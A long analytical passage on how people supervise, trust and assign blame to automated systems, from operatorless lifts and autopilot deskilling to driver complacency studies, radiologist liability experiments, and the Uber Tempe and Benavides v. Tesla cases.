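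Fear explains only part of that delay. According to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the first push-button lifts suited private houses and small apartment buildings, and engineers at the manufacturer Otis didn't design versions for busier buildings until the 1920s. Time's *Goods & Services* reports Otis's claim that its later, electronically controlled system in Evanston, Illinois, was the first to make self-service practical in busy office buildings. If Otis was right, few office workers before then had the chance to use or refuse a self-service lift at work.

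Henn reports that a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. Building owners demanded a change, and manufacturers tried to reassure the public with advertisements showing children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding along.

Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes the "Phantom Voice", a recording that Westinghouse introduced in the lifts of a New York office building in 1954. It asked passengers to press a button for their floor. If someone pressed the red emergency button, it explained how to restart the car, and after a mechanical failure it told passengers to ring the alarm bell. Some lifts also had an emergency phone. American engineers had already published a national safety code for lifts in 1921. Even so, The New Yorker reported in 1954 that owners would keep operators in automatic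 lifts until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing".

The history doesn't show which of these changes reassured people, or whether they just got used to riding. The strike gave owners a reason to install automatic lifts whether or not tenants liked them, and people who worked on high floors had little choice but to get used to them.

Lift passengers now pay no attention to the machinery. This does them no harm because brakes, door locks and inspectors protect them, and nobody expects a passenger to notice a worn cable. The same is largely true of someone who falls asleep in a driverless taxi, but not of a Tesla owner who falls asleep at the wheel, because the driver still has to supervise the car.

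### Autopilots and the loss of skill

Aircraft autopilots need supervision. In 1914, Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early stabiliser near Paris by flying past the judges with both hands in the air. Pilots have since become so used to autopilots that the greater worry is whether they can still fly well without one.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but still leave people to do the parts that can't be automated and to watch the machine. Even a motivated person can't keep a close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

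Operators who only watch also get little practice at doing the job. Yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely intervene. She also warned that later supervisors would lack the experience of the first generation, who had learned the job by hand.

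Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and scan the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots need these skills to notice that the automation is wrong.

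Doctors may lose skills in a similar way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

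In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute complacency to divided attention. In the experiments they review, people tend to miss a machine's failures while doing other tasks, but do much better when watching the machine is their only task. The problem also affects experts such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

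On this account, complacency fits the checking rule, under which checking is worth less as a machine improves. It is therefore not laziness or a mistaken belief that the machine is perfect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

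### Weeks in a partly automated car

Partly automated cars let researchers watch this happen. The driver has to supervise the system, and cameras can record whether they do.

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, tested 30 drivers before and after six to eight weeks with a car with driving automation. In the first session, the drivers seemed to pay more attention with the automation on than when driving themselves. By the second session, their attention with the automation on had dropped significantly on simple roads. As the weeks passed, they also triggered more of the car's warnings, reported less stress and said they were more willing to give up control.

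However, the drivers did more things unrelated to driving over time, whether the automation was on or off. Some of the change may therefore come from getting used to the car. The drivers also used the automation less when the driving was demanding, so they had not stopped thinking about risk.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, has run similar studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent each of 29 drivers a Volvo for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controls speed and steering, but the driver must keep their hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. The table shows the share of motorway driving time each group spent on distractions such as phones, food or grooming.

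| When the group drove | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

In the first two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. These drivers were at first more careful with the automation than without it, but by the end they were less careful. However, the rise in the first group was not statistically significant, and the 24.7% in the second group comes from only about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist.

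The drivers in the last row were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They did more motorway driving than the others, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier training had emphasised its limits. Either difference, or the software updates, might explain why they had no cautious period.

The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) quotes Reagan as saying that drivers used to Pilot Assist were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. This often-repeated figure comes from an earlier analysis of the ten drivers in the first row, so it isn't independent evidence. Even in the last two weeks, these drivers had both hands off the wheel for only 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist.

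Automating the steering seems to matter most. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers in the earlier analysis were less likely to disengage when using only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering, than when driving manually. That changed little over time.

In Mueller, Gershon and colleagues' *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. If the car didn't detect a driver's hands on the wheel, it flashed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

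| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Hands on the wheel when an alert began | 80% | 43% |

The drivers let reminders start more often but stopped them before they escalated. By the fourth week, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. This might show growing trust in the car, or only that they had learned how long they could ignore it. David Harkey, president of IIHS, favours the second explanation in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). He says people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn from the car that this counts as paying attention.

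Mueller and colleagues measured behaviour only around the alerts, so the figures don't show how attentive drivers were over whole trips. Drivers also differed greatly, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out.

Drivers relax more at some moments than at others. In *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024) studied Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free driving system. Drivers checked their mirrors or looked over their shoulder for nearly every automated lane change, and kept doing so as they gained experience. Complacency is more likely on long, uneventful stretches than during a lane change, which is brief and obviously risky.

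Some loss of readiness doesn't depend on familiarity. In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) put 30 young men with no experience of automation in a driving simulator. The men braked for obstacles about a second later when supervising the car than when driving it themselves. A car going 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in a second. Men who trusted other people more reacted more slowly when supervising, although they had reported less trust in automation beforehand. They may have carried a social habit over to a machine, but the sample is small and the researchers tested several other traits, so the link could be due to chance.

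### What a first ride changes

People who have ridden in a driverless car may have been more at ease with the idea before they got in. Surveying the same people before and after a ride avoids this problem. Liu and Xu (2020) did this in *Public attitude toward self-driving vehicles on public roads* and found that direct experience made ambivalent people more positive. But volunteers who have just enjoyed a free ride may want to please the researchers. A stronger test would offer free first rides by lottery and also survey the people who didn't win one.

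A first drive in a car that still needs supervision doesn't seem to make people complacent. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota with partial automation for about an hour on Dutch roads. Twelve had never used adaptive cruise control. Afterwards, participants said they would watch the road at least as much as in manual driving and would be slightly less willing to text.

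The participants had good reason to be careful, because they had overruled the car's steering about three times a minute. Drivers pay attention when they see a car make small, obvious mistakes, and a better car makes fewer of them. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour after an hour, whereas the Volvo drivers' behaviour changed over weeks.

### Experience with AI in general

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether knowing more about AI protects people from relying on it too much. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The researchers also scored each person's AI background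 from 0 to 1, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with no AI background changed their answer 20% of the time after advice from the AI. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most extensive background. They suggest that people with a moderate background know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

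The evidence for the fall is weaker than it looks. The published coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1.0, but the highest score anyone got was 0.86. At 0.86, the coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The estimated peak is at about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the fall depends on a minority of participants.

Changing an answer could be a reasonable choice. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, and some had read that the system had "undergone extensive testing". The experiment compared different people at a single point in time, so it can't show that learning about AI changes anyone's behaviour.

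Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the right answer. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the people from the original survey.

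The cadets also paid more attention to how much the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that it had been tested extensively, and 4.6% of the time when they read that it was still being tested. The public changed their answers about equally often in both cases. Training may explain the difference, but so may the kind of person West Point admits or the three years between the surveys.

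These results are compatible with the driving studies. Someone who knows a lot about AI has probably heard about many ways it can fail, whereas a driver who spends a month in one reliable car mostly learns that it works. The cadets had also never used this aid before, so they had no chance to become complacent about it.

### How a reliable system weakens its own supervision

A system that rarely fails gives people good reason to trust it, but it also gives them little practice at catching failures. As in the checking rule, let p_M be the machine's error rate, here per trip, and d the share of errors caught. The chance of an uncaught error is then

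p_M × (1 − d).

Suppose a car makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, and the driver catches every error while watching the road and none while distracted. The first two rows below use the distraction rates of the ten Volvo drivers who drove before the software updates. The other rows are hypothetical.

| | Errors per 100,000 trips | Time distracted | Uncaught errors per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
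| First two weeks | 100 | 5.7% | 5.7 |
| Next two weeks | 100 | 18.8% | 18.8 |
| After an update that halves the errors | 50 | 18.8% | 9.4 |
| A far better car that nobody watches | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |

Halving the errors doesn't make up for the lost attention. The car would have to make about 70% fewer errors to be as safe as it was in the first two weeks. Loss of skill makes this worse. If drivers in the second row also mishandled one in ten of the errors they noticed, d would fall from 81% to 73%, and uncaught errors would rise from 18.8 to about 27.

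This example simplifies how real drivers behave. Some errors are obvious enough for even a distracted driver to notice, and others happen too fast for an attentive driver to catch. But the example shows why improving a system can backfire if it still depends on a supervisor.

In the last row, the car is so reliable that it is safer with nobody watching than the original car was with a careful new driver, so like a modern lift, it doesn't need its passengers' attention. The danger is greatest in between, when a car is reliable enough that its driver stops watching but still needs to be watched. A driver can't tell from uneventful trips alone whether the car still needs watching. Millions of drivers may soon be in this position. Ford alone had 1.22 million vehicles with its supervised hands-free system on the road by the end of 2025, according to its *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150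 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (2026).

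## Who is blamed when a machine errs

If a driver stops watching a reliable car and it hits someone, other people have to divide the fault between the driver and the car. The blame people expect can make them more or less willing to use a machine long before any accident. To find out how people divide blame, researchers usually describe an accident to members of the public and ask who was at fault.

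### Crashes with two drivers

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) told 786 American adults about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a supervisor who could override that driver, and either could be a person or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and a person supervises.

Each participant read two stories. In one, the main driver is on a safe course, but the supervisor swerves into a pedestrian, so only the supervisor errs. In the other, the main driver heads straight for a pedestrian and the supervisor does nothing, so both err. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The blame and causation ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

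| Main driver and supervisor | Main driver's blame, both err | Supervisor's blame, both err | Supervisor's blame, supervisor alone errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, machine | 77.7 | 53.5 | 83.9 |
| Machine, person | 57.2 | 72.7 | 86.9 |
| Person, person | 73.5 | 74.0 | 84.2 |
| Machine, machine | 67.5 | 68.5 | 81.1 |

A supervisor who erred alone got roughly the same blame whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers erred, the machine got 15 to 24 points less blame than the person. The person's blame stayed between 73 and 78 whether or not they shared the car with a machine, but the machine's blame fell from about 68 to between 53 and 57 when it shared the car with a person. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so they weren't simply excusing the machine as the weaker driver.

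In a second study, with 779 people, a fully driverless car that failed to avoid a pedestrian received 75.6 points of blame, and an ordinary human driver who made the same mistake received 75.7. When a person was supervising the self-driving car, the car received only 59.5. A carmaker that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to keep a supervisor in the car, even if the supervisor rarely prevents a crash.

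Passengers in the driverless car got 32.6 points although they did nothing. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see them as accepting some responsibility by getting in. But participants also gave 36.3 points to the car or its maker when an ordinary driver caused the crash, so they may just have been reluctant to give anyone a zero.

The researchers had some reason to expect harsher judgments of machines, because work they cite by Malle and colleagues (2015) suggests that people may blame robots more than humans for the same decision. But that study was about whether to sacrifice one person for the good of many, where people can disagree about what counts as a mistake, while the crash stories involved a clear error.

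This difference in design can't be the whole explanation. Awad and colleagues found no clear difference between blame for people and for machines when they gave 973 people stories in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The lack of a human partner doesn't explain it either, because people blamed the driverless car and the ordinary driver equally. The crash studies show when people blame a machine less, but they don't explain why people might blame a robot more.

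Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when both the driver and the car had made mistakes. They pointed to the first fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, in which neither the car nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. News reports repeated a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it.

Wrongly overriding a car brought its human supervisor more blame (86.9) than failing to correct it (72.7). This gives supervisors a slight reason to leave the car alone when in doubt. But the gap was almost as large when both drivers were human, so it probably has little to do with machines. Causing a death alone, by swerving, may just be worse than sharing in causing one by doing nothing.

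### Doctors who overrule AI advice

Doctors can also be blamed for overruling a machine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 to judge a doctor as jurors might, and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. In the story, a doctor is choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommends either the standard dose, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a dose five times as high. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version.

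Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

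| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German doctors judging a high dose that the AI had recommended. This is clearly a misprint, and the differences reported elsewhere in the paper imply 6.07.)

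Both papers compare doctors who accepted the advice with doctors who rejected it. The table instead sorts the ratings by the dose the patient received, which makes the pattern easier to see. In the 2020 paper, giving the dose the AI advised raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had advised it. Following the AI's advice therefore protected a doctor nearly twice as much as following normal practice did.

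By 2023, the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points to US adults' ratings, and the standard dose added 0.29. The original pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but the effect of the AI's agreement had shrunk to about a third of its former size. People may have become more sceptical of AI in those three years, or the two samples may have differed.

A rating's distance from the top of the scale gives a rough measure of blame. In the 2020 ratings, when the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who accepted got 1.23 points of blame (7 − 5.77) and one who refused got 3.13 (7 − 3.87). A doctor who cared only about avoiding blame should therefore accept the advice unless it was more than 2.5 times as likely to harm the patient as the alternative. With the 2023 ratings, this threshold falls to about 1.5 times.

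When the AI recommended the high dose, the incentive was much weaker. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1.3 in 2020 and 1.07 in 2023, so by 2023 a doctor hoping to avoid blame had almost nothing to gain from either accepting or refusing the advice. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would reject unusual advice from an AI for fear of being sued. On these ratings, doctors have little reason to do so, at least once the hospital uses the system routinely, as it did in the story.

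All participants in these experiments knew that the patient had been harmed. Those who read that a doctor rejected the AI's advice may have concluded that the AI was right, which nobody could have known when the doctor chose the dose. The German doctors were more lenient overall, but even they gave their lowest rating to a colleague who chose the high dose against the AI's advice.

### The cost of disagreeing with a correct AI

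The chemotherapy experiments had no version without AI, so they can't show whether agreeing with an AI protects a doctor from blame or disagreeing with one increases it. A study in *NEJM AI* included a version without AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. One missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

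The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. For the brain bleed, these shares of participants sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
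| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Most of the effect came from added blame when the AI disagreed with the radiologist. Compared with having no AI, an AI that caught the bleed the radiologist missed raised blame of the radiologist by nearly 20 percentage points. An AI that also missed the bleed lowered it by only about six points, a difference small enough to be due to chance in groups of this size.

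These percentages describe individual jurors, but the radiologist's chance of losing depends on the jury's joint decision. If twelve jurors voted independently and a majority decided the verdict, raising each juror's chance of siding with the patient from 56% to 75% would raise the chance of a majority against the radiologist from 56% to about 95%. Real jurors persuade one another, and many juries need more than a bare majority, but a moderate shift in individual opinion can still have a large effect on verdicts.

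Now consider a radiologist who wants only to avoid blame for missed bleeds. If they always report what the AI finds, they miss a bleed only when the AI does, with probability p_M, and half of jurors side with the patient. If they rely on their own reading, they miss one with probability p_H. At worst, the AI has flagged every bleed they miss, so 75% of jurors side with the patient. Copying the AI then brings less blame when

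p_M × 0.50 < p_H × 0.75.

This holds even if the AI misses almost one and a half times as many bleeds as the radiologist, as long as nobody finds out that the radiologist was just copying it. The experiment therefore gives radiologists a reason to defer to a machine that is worse than they are.

The AI will also flag some healthy patients. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reason not to disagree with the AI, because being wrong would count against them. When they go along with a mistaken flag, the patient goes through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests.

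Baird and colleagues tested a possible way to reduce the blame placed on radiologists in a study of 282 mock jurors, published in *Nature Health* in 2026. In the case the jurors considered, an AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The share was 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result.

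That is close to the 56% who sided against a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, though the two studies asked slightly different questions. Reading the scan twice seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Participants may have seen it as a sign of care. Forming an opinion first may also help a radiologist notice when the AI is wrong. But the radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times, so participants were rewarding effort that had not helped the patient.

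Telling jurors how often the AI errs also made them more lenient with radiologists. Michael Bernstein, who led both studies, told Brown University that people often assume AI gets everything right. Someone who believes this will see little excuse for a radiologist who ignored a correct warning. But if 19 in 20 of the AI's warnings were false alarms, ignoring one would look much more reasonable, even if that warning turned out to be correct.

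### The moral crumple zone

Participants in these experiments knew exactly what the person and the machine had done, but after a real accident, people often have to assign blame before they know this. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame then tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

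One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The right response was to push the nose down. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if the pilot had just made a mistake.

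French investigators listed the crew's actions, the pilots' training and the design of the feedback among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish doesn't think a moral crumple zone forms in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. Investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about the overdoses. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

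To test the idea, we need to judge how much control the operator had without looking at who got the blame. Otherwise, every blamed operator will seem to confirm it. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, another of Elish's examples, did shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They did so because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and a misleading reading led them to think there was too much water. Calling them a crumple zone is fair only if most competent operators would have done the same.

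### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the safety driver to do so. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

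The early reaction fits Elish's account. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and the driver could face charges. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

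It is harder to argue that Vasquez had little control. At 45 miles an hour, the car covered about 113 metres in those 5.6 seconds, and an alert driver needs roughly 60 metres to react and stop from that speed. It was night, so Vasquez might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, but the road had street lighting. She had a much better chance of preventing the crash than critics of the Air France pilots might think those pilots had, but she missed it because she was looking at her phone.

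Uber had a lot of control too. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The division testing the cars had no formal safety plan. Elish notes that Uber's software disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. People who supervise automation tend to pay less attention as they get used to it, and the NTSB found that Uber lacked adequate measures to address this.

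The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. That seems a reasonable account of the night, but it understates Uber's role. Vasquez made a bad mistake on one trip, but Uber had chosen a design in which one person's lapse could kill someone on any trip. The moral crumple zone describes only part of this case, because Vasquez deserved a good deal of the blame she took, even though Uber should have shared it.

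### Benavides v. Tesla

A later case ended differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

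In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026), which left 67% for McGee. Tesla owed about $243 million. 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, breaks this down into about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which the jury imposed only on Tesla.

The crash closely resembles the story in which a machine drives, a person supervises and both err. Participants in that experiment gave the person 72.7 points of blame and the machine 57.2, so the machine's share of the total was 44%. The jury gave Tesla a smaller share. The comparison is rough, because participants rated the person and the machine separately and the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. It still suggests that Awad and colleagues were right to expect jurors to hold the person mainly responsible.

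The verdict also counts against Elish's thesis that people tend to protect a technology by blaming its nearest operator. McGee was an obvious person to blame. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports that Tesla's lawyers complained he had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. Jurors could easily have blamed only him, but they also held Tesla responsible and ordered it to pay punitive damages far larger than the compensation.

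According to Electrek, jurors saw internal Tesla material and could weigh how the company marketed Autopilot. News readers rarely see such evidence in the first days after a crash. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that even the name was misleading. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that a pre-trial ruling mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, which said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

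This fits Elish's explanation of the Therac-25, where a long investigation led to the manufacturer. The thesis may therefore hold in a narrower form, that operators take too much of the blame at first and less as evidence about the design comes out. The Uber case is a problem for that version, because Vasquez was convicted more than three years after investigators published their criticisms of Uber. The type of case may matter more than how much time has passed. Prosecutors had charged one person, and the court had to judge what she did. In a civil case, the victims have good reason to pursue a company that can afford to pay, and jurors can divide the fault.

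McGee also had plenty of control, since he could have kept his eyes on the road. The case is good evidence that a jury will look beyond a careless operator, but it shows little about how jurors would treat an operator with little control. It is also only one verdict, and lawyers are more likely to take such a case to trial when they have strong evidence against the manufacturer.

The verdict could still be overturned on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business and legal groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

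The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to the $43 million, Tesla would owe about $172 million in total. The jury's finding that Tesla was one-third responsible would stand, and so would the case's main challenge to the moral crumple zone. Throwing out the whole verdict would weaken that challenge but not remove it, because the jurors would still have blamed Tesla even if the law didn't allow them to make it pay.

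## How people behave when they must answer for the result

To protect themselves, people who expect blame for a machine's error can stop using the machine, check it more carefully, or follow it and point to its advice if something goes wrong. Their choice seems to depend partly on what they have to answer for.

### Answering for accuracy in a flight simulator

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Holding students accountable for other aspects of the task, such as speed, didn't reduce these errors.

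Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a similar experiment in which 80 students kept an aircraft symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that told them when to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges were always right.

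Overconfidence in the aid can't explain this, because students thought it was right about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. They also handled more events correctly with the aid than without it (88.7 versus 83.7). The best approach was to use the aid and glance at the gauges. Students have a reason to do that when they must answer for accuracy, but having to answer for speed is a reason to skip the glance.

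Professional pilots responded differently to accountability. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing it on pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already answer for their flying every working day. But some pilots felt accountable anyway for how they used the automation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots and students who felt this way were more likely to check that the automation was working correctly, and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful people may feel more accountable.

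### Answering for the process or the outcome

In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished accountability for how someone reaches a decision from accountability for how it turns out. In laboratory studies, the first kind has mostly led to better judgments. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists studies in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities more accurately. One explanation is that it directs people's attention to their method, whereas accountability for outcomes only requires them to be right. It may also be less stressful, because people know they will be safe from blame if they follow a defensible procedure.

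The distinction between accountability for process and accountability for outcomes fits the pilots better than the students. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were thinking about process. But accuracy is an outcome, and students who had to answer for it also did better. A simpler explanation for the students is that accountability helps when people must answer for what careless reliance damages, which in their case was accuracy.

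The two kinds of accountability also give people different incentives to check. Suppose a penalty F follows only if the machine errs, a check would have caught the error, and someone later discovers it. Skipping the check then costs, on average,

p_M × d × s × F,

where s is the chance of discovery, and p_M and d are the error rate and the share of errors caught, as in the checking rule. If a supervisor instead reviews a share q of all decisions and imposes a penalty K whenever nobody checked, skipping costs q × K. With p_M = 1%, d = 0.5, s = 0.5 and F = 10,000 euros, the first expression gives 25 euros. Reviewing one decision in ten with a penalty of 250 euros gives the same incentive, although the penalty is 40 times smaller.

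If the machine improves until it errs once in a thousand decisions, the incentive from the outcome penalty falls to 2.50 euros, while the incentive from the reviews stays at 25 euros. The reviews therefore keep people alert as a system becomes more reliable, but they could also keep people checking long after the checks have stopped being worth the time.

Reviews can also encourage people to follow procedure without much thought. Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory participants didn't know which procedures their evaluators preferred, so they had to think broadly to defend themselves. Employees usually do know, and may follow accepted practice even when it's bad. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise what was acceptable to those they answered to over what was most accurate. If a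 hospital's accepted practice is to follow the AI, a doctor there could satisfy a reviewer without looking at the scan.

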